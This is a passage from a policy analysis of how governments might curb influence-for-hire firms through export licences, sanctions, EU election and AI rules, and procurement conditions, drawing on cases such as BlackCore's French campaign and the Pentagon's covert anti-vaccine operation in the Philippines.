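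Israel's 2007 defence export law looks broader on paper, because it covers know-how about how security forces organise, train and operate, as well as equipment. The State Comptroller of Israel (2025) notes that no Israeli citizen, resident or company may promote or broker a defence export without a marketing licence. If officials decided that Team Jorge's methods were defence know-how, the rule could apply to Tal Hanan and to the Israelis among the intermediaries who led undercover reporters to him. A vendor would answer that its staff taught social media marketing, which was part of BlackCore's course in Angola.

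Israel may soon control more civilian services too. Shibolet describes a draft law, published in March 2026, that would require licences for brokering and technical assistance involving civilian dual-use items and make company officers personally liable for violations. It would also let officials control unlisted items that might contribute to weapons of mass destruction, sanctions evasion or terrorism. Those grounds do not include interference in a foreign election, and adding it would be a major policy change even though it would require little new text.

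### Former officials

The 2022 US law that limits foreign work by former intelligence staff would cover someone who went straight from a designated post to a foreign government's influence unit. It would not normally cover an army psychological operations officer, who may never have held an intelligence post.

A separate American rule requires retired military personnel to get permission before working for a foreign government. The Washington Post reported in 2022 that officials had approved about 95 per cent of more than 500 requests since 2015. The rule generally does not cover people who leave the forces without a military pension, or who join a private firm with no foreign government behind it.

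These restrictions depend on a person's employer and past job. The government instead based its prosecution of the Project Raven operatives on the work itself, which allowed it to charge Americans in Abu Dhabi. A similar rule for influence work would have to define the forbidden service, which the State Department proposal does not do.

### BlackCore under three kinds of licence

Suppose Israel had adopted three rules before 2026. The first requires a licence to export persona-management software, the second requires a licence to run or teach influence operations for a foreign client, and the third bars former intelligence and psychological operations staff from doing such work without permission. BlackCore's two best-documented projects would have fared differently under these rules.

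| Rule | The course in Angola | The campaign in France |
|---|---|---|
| Software licence | Applies only if the trainees received a program or a login | Does not apply if the operators kept their tools and posted from Israel |
| Service licence | Applies if the Angolan government was the client | Applies only if a foreign client paid |
| Rule on former staff | Applies only if a trainer had held a covered post | Applies only if an operator had held a covered post |

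The Angolan trainees apparently worked with Facebook and a spreadsheet. BlackCore may have given them access to its persona tools, but nobody has shown this, and ready-made Facebook accounts are not software. The firm could have complied with a licensing rule on software exports by running the training without exporting its programs.

A service licence would have fitted the course much better. BlackCore would have had to name the client, describe the lessons and give the dates. An official could have asked why government employees needed an invented news outlet and which citizens would see its posts.

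Israel could still have approved the course. Angola had bought online influence work from an Israeli firm before, and VIGINUM cites Stanford's work on Mind Force as an example. Israel could have attached a condition that the trainees would not target the government's domestic critics, but it would have had no practical way to enforce that condition once the course ended.

In France, requiring a licence to export software would have achieved almost nothing. Meta told Reuters that the activity originated in Israel, according to The Jerusalem Post. The operators could post Facebook comments and publish WordPress websites from home, so their messages crossed a border without their tools. The European regulation counts sending software electronically as an export, but a Facebook comment is not software.

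Whether the service licence rule applies depends on who ordered the campaign, which investigators do not know. If the client was French or from another foreign country, the campaign was an export of services. If the client was Israeli, or if the operators acted on their own initiative, there was no foreign buyer and the rule would not apply.

Israel could close that gap by requiring a licence for any paid influence operation aimed at voters abroad, wherever the client lived. Someone planning to accuse a French candidate falsely of rape would not apply for a licence, but the rule would make them easier to prosecute. Prosecutors would only have to prove that the accused had run the operation for payment without a licence, not that the accusation was false or had changed votes.

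Prosecutors enforcing an Israeli export law would still have to find the accused. VIGINUM found no sign that BlackCore, Electric Marinade or Omri Systems legally existed, so there might be no company to charge. Some of the work took place outside Israel. A February 2026 video shows one person near the Panthéon in Paris with a flag of the invented Catholic movement and another elsewhere in the city with its leaflet. Somebody also put up the QR codes in Marseille. French police could look for these people without an Israeli export law.

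VIGINUM also found the name of the persona tool in a web address belonging to Iron Mind, whose company was registered in Sweden in October 2025. The shared name does not show that Iron Mind took part in any campaign. A software firm in Sweden exports under EU and Swedish rules, but a program that manages personas does not meet the EU definition of a surveillance item.

### What a licence could add

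The best argument for a licence is that it would put the client's name on record before a campaign begins. Investigators have repeatedly found the accounts used in a campaign but not who paid for it, as with Team Jorge, Fazze and the French elections. An individual export licence under the European Union regulation covers one exporter and one end user or consignee. A similar licence for influence services would make it an offence for the seller to withhold the client's name from officials.

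The State Department argued more broadly that some military assistance can destabilise a region as much as supplying weapons can, or more. It wanted to review such assistance before anyone provided it, and said that knowing the recipients and purpose would help it judge the wider effects. The law firm ArentFox Schiff called the new entries for intelligence and military assistance "an excellent idea".

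The draft law that Shibolet describes includes personal criminal liability, which would suit this trade because managers could still be prosecuted if their firm disappeared, as BlackCore's website did. A duty to know the client would also cover respectable companies that handle part of the work, such as an advertising group that passes on a government's money. European exporters of surveillance items already have a similar duty to report risky buyers.

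In February 2026 the US Commerce Department announced that Applied Materials, which makes chip equipment, had agreed to pay about $252 million for shipping equipment through South Korea to a blacklisted Chinese customer without a licence. Shibolet notes that this was double the value of the transactions. Fear of a similar penalty would probably keep large, respectable agencies out of secret influence work, and small firms would then find it harder to hire those agencies for advertising and distribution.

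### The objections

The most practical objection is that a definition wide enough to cover AIMS could also cover ordinary marketing software, such as a tool that lets a shoe company manage accounts in 20 countries. The first draft of the American spyware rules was also too broad. European lawmakers treated marketing tools as low-risk when they wrote the surveillance rules. The objection is strong against a control on software but weaker against a control on paid, secret work for a foreign government, which ordinary marketing rarely involves.

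Open-weight models make an export control on AI itself hard to justify. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, concluded that there was not enough evidence to restrict the release of open weights. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and be ready to act. AI persuasion has become better documented since then, but open-weight models have also spread, and no government can recall copies already downloaded around the world.

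Free speech is a deeper problem, especially in the United States. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued the government because he needed an export licence to publish encryption code. In 1999 a federal appeals court panel ruled that the licensing system was an unconstitutional restraint on his speech. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case with more judges, but the government loosened its rules before the rehearing. A law that required an official's permission to publish a political argument abroad would be easier to challenge in court than the encryption rules were.

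Requiring disclosure is safer than requiring permission. The Foreign Agents Registration Act requires people like Brad Parscale to label their material, but they don't need permission to distribute it. In 1987 the US Supreme Court upheld the act's treatment of foreign films as "political propaganda", partly because the label did not stop anyone from showing them. Researchers at INSS prefer to target stolen accounts, criminal hosting and other illegal services, which governments can shut down without judging what anyone said.

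Licensing also leaves the decision to governments that use influence operations or profit from them. Israel reportedly paid both STOIC and Clock Tower X, and it licensed Pegasus in line with its diplomacy. Israel's Defense Export Control Agency says it considers human rights, but it also describes defence exports as an asset that "broadens political influence". Such an agency might refuse a licence for work against a friendly government and approve the same work against a hostile one.

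The agency is also trying to make exporting easier. The law firm Herzog, in *Winds of Change at the Defense Export Control Agency* (2025), expected reforms to lighten the burden on hundreds of exporters. Most of these firms sell nothing like fake personas, but an agency that is cutting paperwork is unlikely to choose to take on a large new category of licences.

An export licence might help a vendor's sales. The claim that Britain once placed SCL's method under export control made the method sound like a weapon, though no licence has come to light. BBS Bilisim already advertises its voter-targeting product as "military-grade", and an official licence would give such firms a more convincing selling point.

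These objections leave room for a narrow rule. It could cover paid influence operations and training for foreign governments, political parties or their agents when the client's role is secret, and require the seller to record who the client is. It would not control models or general software. It would be useful mainly against firms with offices, bank accounts and managers within reach of the police.

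### Sanctions

Sanctions do not require a definition of persuasion software, because they apply to a named person or company, whatever it sells. The standard of proof can also be lower than in a criminal trial. In January 2026 the EU's General Court ruled on an export ban that the EU had imposed on a Sri Lankan company for passing on electronic parts used in Russian drones. According to Shibolet, the court held that the EU did not have to prove the company had intended any harm.

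Sanctions can also apply to work a person does abroad. In February 2026 an American agreed to pay almost $3.8 million for managing Syrian property companies while the companies were under US sanctions. An American former officer who worked for a sanctioned foreign propaganda firm could face similar penalties.

Sanctions require an identified target. A paper by Ben-Am and Michlin-Shapir of INSS cites the EU's finding that investigators could not attribute 65 per cent of the foreign manipulation they detected. France could not have sanctioned BlackCore's client because it did not know who the client was. The Social Design Agency's operation continued from Russia even after governments named it.

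American sanctions also have an exception for speech. Since 1988 Congress has barred presidents from using their emergency economic powers to restrict trade in informational materials, and judges relied on this in 2020 when they blocked Donald Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. The Treasury can still freeze a propaganda firm's money and forbid Americans to produce new material for it.

The INSS paper recommends acting against shared services, which governments can do without knowing who is sponsoring a campaign. In May 2026 Dutch financial investigators seized about 800 servers from WorkTitans, a hosting company that three Iranian hacking groups had used. That case concerned spying, so it is only indirect evidence about influence campaigns. BlackCore's French sites would have been hard to stop this way because they relied largely on legitimate companies such as Cloudflare.

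### Rules where the message arrives

Unlike export law, the EU's AI Act applies to the French campaign, because it covers companies abroad if people in the EU encounter what their systems produce. Since February 2025, its Article 5 has banned AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the system appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a choice they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The maximum fine for a large company is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

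Each part of that test would be a problem in the French case. The operators used AI images and apparently AI-written comments, and they were clearly trying to deceive. But a person could have written the false rape accusation, and the ban does not cover lies told without AI. VIGINUM also found that the campaign had very little visibility, which would make it hard to show that it impaired anyone's decision.

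The most persuasive systems in the experiments might be legal. European Commission guidelines published in February 2025 distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is open about its aims and respects people's judgement. A campaign chatbot that identified itself and overwhelmed a voter with checkable claims could well be lawful, even if some claims were wrong.

The act separately classes systems meant to influence how people vote as high-risk, unless voters never see the systems' output, as with a program that schedules canvassers. Makers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep records and allow human oversight. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them.

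The EU's regulation on political advertising, which took full effect on 10 October 2025, covers messages by both humans and machines. Paid political messages must carry a label and give the sponsor's name and the price. In the three months before a vote, companies may not sell political advertising services to sponsors from outside the EU. The regulation also restricts the use of personal data to target political advertisements online.

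The French municipal elections came five months later. If a foreign client paid for the advertisements against François Piquemal, the regulation prohibited the sale. Newspapers and platforms must ask who is sponsoring an advertisement, which gives them a chance to notice a suspicious buyer before publishing it. But the sponsor can lie, and when a client pays someone to post under fake personas, no publisher checks who is paying.

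Google and Meta responded by no longer carrying political advertising in the EU from the autumn of 2025, complaining that the rules were unworkable. Their withdrawal removed a cheap way for honest candidates to reach voters, and did less harm to sponsors who disguise their advertisements or rely on fake accounts.

In a French Senate report, *Rapport d'information sur le bouclier européen de la démocratie*, Marie and Morin-Desailly (2026) describe the EU's wider plan to protect elections as resting mostly on existing rules, often without new money. They want the Commission to publish guidance on advertising archives, set stricter requirements against fake accounts, and use its existing powers to impose fines. They also cite a survey by the French media regulator in which 54 per cent of people under 25 said they now get their news mainly through AI tools. The advertising rules are poorly suited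 to that habit, because a chatbot that repeats a sponsor's website usually does so without payment, and its answer need not carry the website's label.

The AI Act bans manipulative systems on the EU market, but it does not stop a European company from making one and selling it only to customers elsewhere. The European Parliament proposed closing this gap in 2023, but the final law left the proposal out.

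A single member state could partly fill this gap. EU law lets each country require export licences for dual-use items not on the EU list, for reasons of public security or human rights, and the Netherlands used this power in 2023 to control advanced chip-making equipment. France could add persona-management software that can also serve military purposes to its own list. But a French firm could still keep the software in Paris and run the campaign for its foreign client from there.

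## Could governments use their purchasing power?

A government that buys influence work could refuse to hire firms that also run covert campaigns for private clients. US contracts are large enough for some firms to take that threat seriously. But the US military has run covert campaigns with fake personas, and it criticised the main contractor on one of them in its own review, then hired the company again.

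### What the US military buys

The covert pro-American network that researchers described in 2022 belonged to US Central Command, according to The Intercept's *Pentagon Document* (2025). Its accounts on Twitter and Facebook pushed bogus news articles and attracted little interest.

Interaksyon's *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024), a reprint of a Reuters investigation published that June, describes at least 300 accounts on X that posed as Filipinos, nearly all created in the summer of 2020. They used a Tagalog slogan meaning "China is the virus" and attacked Chinese masks, test kits and Sinovac's Covid vaccine. In Central Asia and the Middle East, the operators told Muslims that Chinese vaccines contained pork gelatin.

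Soldiers and contractors ran the campaign from MacDill Air Force Base, whose contracting office had sought persona-management software in 2010. At least six senior State Department officials objected, but a secret 2019 order let commanders bypass them. In spring 2021 the White House told the military to stop, but some deceptive posts continued into that summer.

A senior defence official confirmed the campaign, and the Pentagon stood by its decision to run it, according to *Pentagon Stands by Secret Anti-Vaccination Disinformation Campaign in Philippines After Reuters Report* (2024). The campaign's effect is unknown. Few Filipinos had accepted vaccination by mid-2021, but many had distrusted vaccines since a dengue programme in 2016.

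A person with direct knowledge of the Pentagon's review told Reuters that the main contractor was General Dynamics IT, and that the reviewers faulted the company for doing too little to hide where the accounts came from. The reviewers also found that military leaders had too little control over their contractors. Nobody has reported that the Pentagon penalised the company.

In February 2024, GDIT announced a $493 million order from US Special Operations Command for "technical and mission support services" (GDIT, 2024). Reuters reported that the work would continue the clandestine influence services. The defence contractor SOSi won a major part of the work as a subcontractor, according to WashingtonExec's *SOSi to Support GDIT on $493M SOCOM Contract* (2024). None of these accounts gives the share of the money spent on influence work.

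*Deep Dive*, Greany's 2026 slides on the command's service contracts, lists three other influence contracts, worth $9 million, $91.3 million and $23.5 million. All three were due to end by late September, and the command was choosing a supplier for a successor called FUSION. The contract database HigherGov estimates that the $9 million order pays for eight people on average. Over the order's six and a half years, that is about $175,000 per person per year, so the state is mainly buying expertise.

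In 2025, Special Operations Command also listed AI agents among the technology it hoped to buy within five to seven years. The agents would collect online posts, answer them and "suppress dissenting arguments". The software would also gain access to the profiles and networks of people who try to discredit the command's messages, and use what it finds to influence those people. Planners would test campaigns on simulations of whole societies. A spokesman told The Intercept that humans would oversee the systems and that the operations do not target Americans.

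Some smaller steps are under way. The command has given Aptima, an American company, a small research award for AI that tracks how stories spread and how audiences respond. Wasickanin reports that the Army's new psychological operations course includes AI, although the course has shifted from messaging large populations towards influencing enemy commanders.

Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council, a former Pentagon adviser, expects AI to make such campaigns "stupider, not more effective", because a model's output may confirm what planners want to believe. This planning problem could persist even if the model produces good arguments.

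### Conditions a contract could carry

A ministry could put six conditions on an influence contractor. US defence contracting has parts of most of them.

| Condition | Does it exist now? | How a breach might come to light |
|---|---|---|
| No covert political work for other clients | No known clause | Platform investigations, leaks, a client's records |
| No reuse of methods or data | Partly. Contractors may not release contract information without approval, but usually keep the software they write | Matching code, or invented entries planted in a dataset |
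| A waiting period for staff | For some former officials, but no known rule for contractors' staff | Online job profiles, payroll records |
| Disclosure of clients | Partly. Firms with security clearance must report large foreign income | Comparison with bank records and foreign-agent filings |
| Audit | Yes, for costs charged to the contract | Auditors checking invoices |
| Exclusion for breach | Yes, usually for up to three years | A finding under any other condition |

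The closest model for a ban on outside political work is the 2023 US order on spyware, which takes a vendor's other customers into account. A US defence law from December 2023 also requires consulting firms seeking Pentagon contracts either to certify that they do not consult for the Chinese or Russian governments, or for certain other foreign bodies, or to have a plan to manage the conflict of interest.

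This law applies to only one industry category, management and technical consulting. The Govly database lists what appears to be the General Dynamics order under engineering, so the law may not cover the largest known influence contract. A firm that smeared French candidates for a private client would also not have to declare that work.

Greany's slides mention an "Enterprise OCI contract" with 25 active task orders. In American procurement, OCI normally means organisational conflict of interest, where a firm's other work could bias its advice or give it an unfair advantage in bidding. Special Operations Command therefore seems to have staff who already check suppliers' other work. But the conflict rules protect the buyer, and a condition on suppliers' political work would have to protect foreign voters as well.

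A ban on reuse would go against current policy. Aptima's award comes from a programme meant partly to help small firms sell what they develop with public money, and the firms generally keep the rights to it. That makes sense for most inventions. The Pentagon could make an exception by taking ownership of persona-management software and population profiles, but employees would still know how to do target audience analysis.

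For the same reason, the waiting period is probably the most useful of the six conditions and the hardest to impose fairly. An analyst who may not sell influence work for a year needs another income. If the government paid each of the eight people on the $9 million order half of their annual $175,000 for a year after the order ended, it would cost about $700,000, or 8 per cent of the order's value. Reservists, who usually have civilian jobs too, would need a different rule.

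Auditing would need less new law. When the government repays a company's costs, its auditors can check how the company divides shared expenses, such as rent, among its customers. This already shows them part of the company's outside business, but they are checking for overcharging. A new contract clause could let them ask who paid for a particular project and what the staff did.

The government can also pause work while it investigates, as it did with ICE's Paragon contract. *Provisions and Clauses* (2026), the contract terms for a federal research programme, includes standard clauses on inspecting research and on stop-work orders.

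### What the threat is worth

Suppose a firm earns a profit S from state contracts and could earn a further profit F from work that its contract forbids. If it takes the forbidden work, it gains F and has a probability p of losing S. A firm that cares only about profit will comply if

p × S > F.

If 80 of every 100 units of profit come from the state and 20 from forbidden work, p must exceed 20/80, or 0.25.

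| State profit | Forbidden profit | Chance of losing the contract needed to deter the firm |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | 5 | Over 5% |
| 80 | 20 | Over 25% |
| 60 | 40 | Over 67% |
| 50 | 50 | No chance is high enough |
| 20 | 80 | No chance is high enough |
| 0 | Any | No chance is high enough |

The 80–20 split is an assumption suggested by one account of SCL's business. Published prices suggest the opposite, since they show far more money from Trump's 2016 campaign than from the Ministry of Defence. If political work brought in most of SCL's profit, even certain exclusion from government contracts would not have made it give up that work.

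Longer exclusion from state contracts lowers the value of p needed to deter a breach. If a breach costs the firm three years of those contracts and the forbidden job is a single campaign, the firm risks 240 units to gain 20, so p need only exceed about 8 per cent. A penalty on top of the lost contracts would lower that threshold further.

But p depends on someone discovering the breach and the government then acting on it. If half of all breaches come to light and officials drop the supplier in 40 per cent of those cases, p is 20 per cent, too low to deter the 80–20 firm in the one-year calculation. The record on discovery is poor, because investigators have often found the fake accounts without identifying the client or the firm.

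Governments have a worse record of acting against suppliers. General Dynamics IT is not known to have broken a condition on outside work, but the Pentagon's reviewers had criticised its performance, and it still won a far larger contract than most influence firms will ever get. An executive who saw this would reasonably guess that the military does not easily drop a supplier it depends on.

The threat of losing government contracts has no effect on a firm that has none. BlackCore is not known to have had a contract with the Israeli government, so an Israeli procurement condition probably would not have affected it. Black Iceberg Holdings, described in Nextgov/FCW's *Inside America's next information war*, may be an American example. Its founder, Maggie Feldman-Piltch, said the company asked adult-content creators with North Korean soldiers among their subscribers to show everyday comforts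 on camera, such as a full refrigerator. The article names no government customer. If the company has none, the Pentagon has no contract to withhold, even though the company's work appears to serve American aims.

### AI companies as suppliers

In July 2025 the Pentagon chose Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to help it apply AI to national security work (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). These companies set conditions for their customers, including governments, so in this case the sellers may be the ones restricting influence work.

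Anthropic's published terms for governments are the most explicit on this point. In *Expanding access to Claude for government*, Anthropic said it had made contractual exceptions allowing selected agencies to use Claude for lawful foreign intelligence analysis, including finding other countries' covert influence campaigns. It kept its other restrictions, including the one on disinformation campaigns. That restriction would rule out something like the vaccine campaign, but it is less clear that it would rule out a hidden sponsor spreading true statements, which is a common kind of influence operation.

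OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 ban political campaigning and foreign or domestic election interference. Those bans cover much of what influence-for-hire firms sell, but they don't clearly cover a military campaign to discourage people from joining an insurgency. AI companies may also agree to different terms with a ministry in contracts the public can't read.

In 2026, a dispute over such terms went to court. Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to AI Spectrum India's *Anthropic reaffirms US defence commitment after cutting off China linked access*. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk and told military contractors not to do business with it.

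The dispute does not seem to have been about influence work. TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'* also describes it as one over autonomous weapons and surveillance. The absence of influence work from the list does not show that Anthropic accepted it. The company's earlier statement kept the restriction on disinformation, and the list may contain only the uses on which the two sides could not agree.

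Two courts reached different results. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic, finding that its designation as a supply chain risk was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Her ruling left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude but not to bar its contractors from unrelated business with Anthropic (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

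On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the blacklisting (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The court found "ample support" for the supply chain risk label, with one judge dissenting, and Anthropic was considering its options (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). The court doesn't hear appeals from California, so its decision did not directly overrule Lin.

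Lin's distinction is useful for thinking about influence contractors. A ministry is choosing its supplier when it declines to renew a firm's contract because the firm runs smear campaigns. Ordering every other contractor to shun the firm is closer to a sanction, and a ministry that does so should expect a lawsuit. A condition that bidders know about before they sign would be easier to defend than a punishment announced afterwards.

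Governments would find it hard to discipline the large AI companies through procurement, because government work is a small part of those companies' income. They can refuse terms that a specialist defence contractor would accept. In the dispute, Anthropic kept its two limits and lost its Pentagon business.

Still, the Pentagon can add conditions to AI purchases quickly. In October 2026 it sent its buyers guidance to support Donald Trump's directives on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). A similar memo could require AI suppliers to report the influence-for-hire accounts they ban and any evidence of who the client was. Anthropic and OpenAI already publish some of this voluntarily. But a government that can tell suppliers what counts as neutral could also use that power to shape the answers their models give the public.

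### Secret contracts and few suppliers

Nobody outside the government can check a condition in a contract they have never seen. Nothing in the General Dynamics announcement would give a reader reason to suspect that the order involved influence work.

However, the condition concerns the firm's work for other clients, and the secrecy applies only to its work for the state. An employee who learns that the firm is smearing a foreign politician for a private client could report it without revealing a military secret. The government could publish the standard wording of the conditions while keeping the contracts classified. Officials might still ignore a breach that only they knew about, so Congress would need a regular count of breaches and waivers.

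The shortage of suppliers is a more serious problem, because an official who excludes a firm may have to stop an operation. FUSION may make this worse, because if one supplier takes over work from three contracts worth a combined $124 million or so, dropping it would interrupt all three.

There may be more competition than the objection suggests. Govly and HigherGov record full and open competition for the orders they list, although neither shows how many firms made a serious bid. The government also has milder penalties than exclusion. General Dynamics' order has a one-year base period and four option years, so officials can choose each year not to renew it without proving a breach. The order also pays the company's costs plus a fee that depends partly on how officials grade the work. Officials could reduce that fee for a breach and keep the operation running, so they would be much more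 likely to impose some penalty, even if it were smaller.

### When the buyer wants the forbidden service

Armed forces that run covert campaigns may not mind contractors doing so for other clients, and may even prefer suppliers with private experience. Support for more influence work is also growing inside the US defence establishment. *Artificial Intelligence and Military Information Support Operations in Strategic Competition* (2025), a paper from the Joint Special Operations University, urges special operations forces to build AI into their doctrine, including deepfake "counter-messaging". William Marcellino of RAND told The Intercept that countering Chinese and Russian campaigns probably requires AI on a similar scale.

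Someone who accepts that argument could still support the conditions, because they would let the military run its own operations and only stop its contractors from selling the same tools elsewhere. Commanders also have a selfish reason to want that restriction. VIGINUM connected BlackCore's work in France to other operations partly through shared servers and accounts. If a military contractor used the same fake personas for the Pentagon and a politician, a journalist investigating the politician could expose the Pentagon's operation too.

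Commanders could still decide that the risk was acceptable, so the rule should not be left to the office that buys the service. In 2021 the White House ordered the vaccine campaign to stop. The Pentagon later withdrew parts of the 2019 order, made commanders work closely with American diplomats and restricted messaging aimed at whole populations. These changes came after outsiders complained, which suggests that rules for contractors would also need outside pressure. CSIS's *Channeling Augustus* makes a case for using AI agents in offensive information operations, with humans in charge of validating sources. That safeguard concerns the quality of the state's own work and does not cover what a contractor does for other clients.

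### New owners and new names

A company that loses its contracts can close and reopen under another name. Gaby van den Berg registered Emic a week before SCL filed for insolvency, and Emic later sold training to the Dutch and Canadian militaries. In OCCRP's *Governments Have Failed to Learn from the Cambridge Analytica Scandal* (2020), Briant called for procurement rules to stop governments from hiring companies spun off from firms under active investigation.

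Her proposal would have covered Emic at the right time, since investigators took years to finish with SCL. It would also penalise people before anyone had found wrongdoing. Van den Berg has denied any part in SCL's controversial campaigns, though a former senior employee said Van den Berg had worked on the St Kitts campaign for several months. Lee Rowland, who worked for both companies, told Briant that the training itself did not trouble him, but he worried about who would use the method and thought it needed regulation.

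American rules already let officials exclude individuals and affiliated companies from government contracts, as well as the offending firm. A narrower version of Briant's proposal would use that power against the managers who approved the forbidden work, and require every bidder to declare whether any of those managers now owns, runs or advises the bidder. The conditions should also bind the whole corporate group. Otherwise a firm could keep its state and political work in separate companies, as SCL did.
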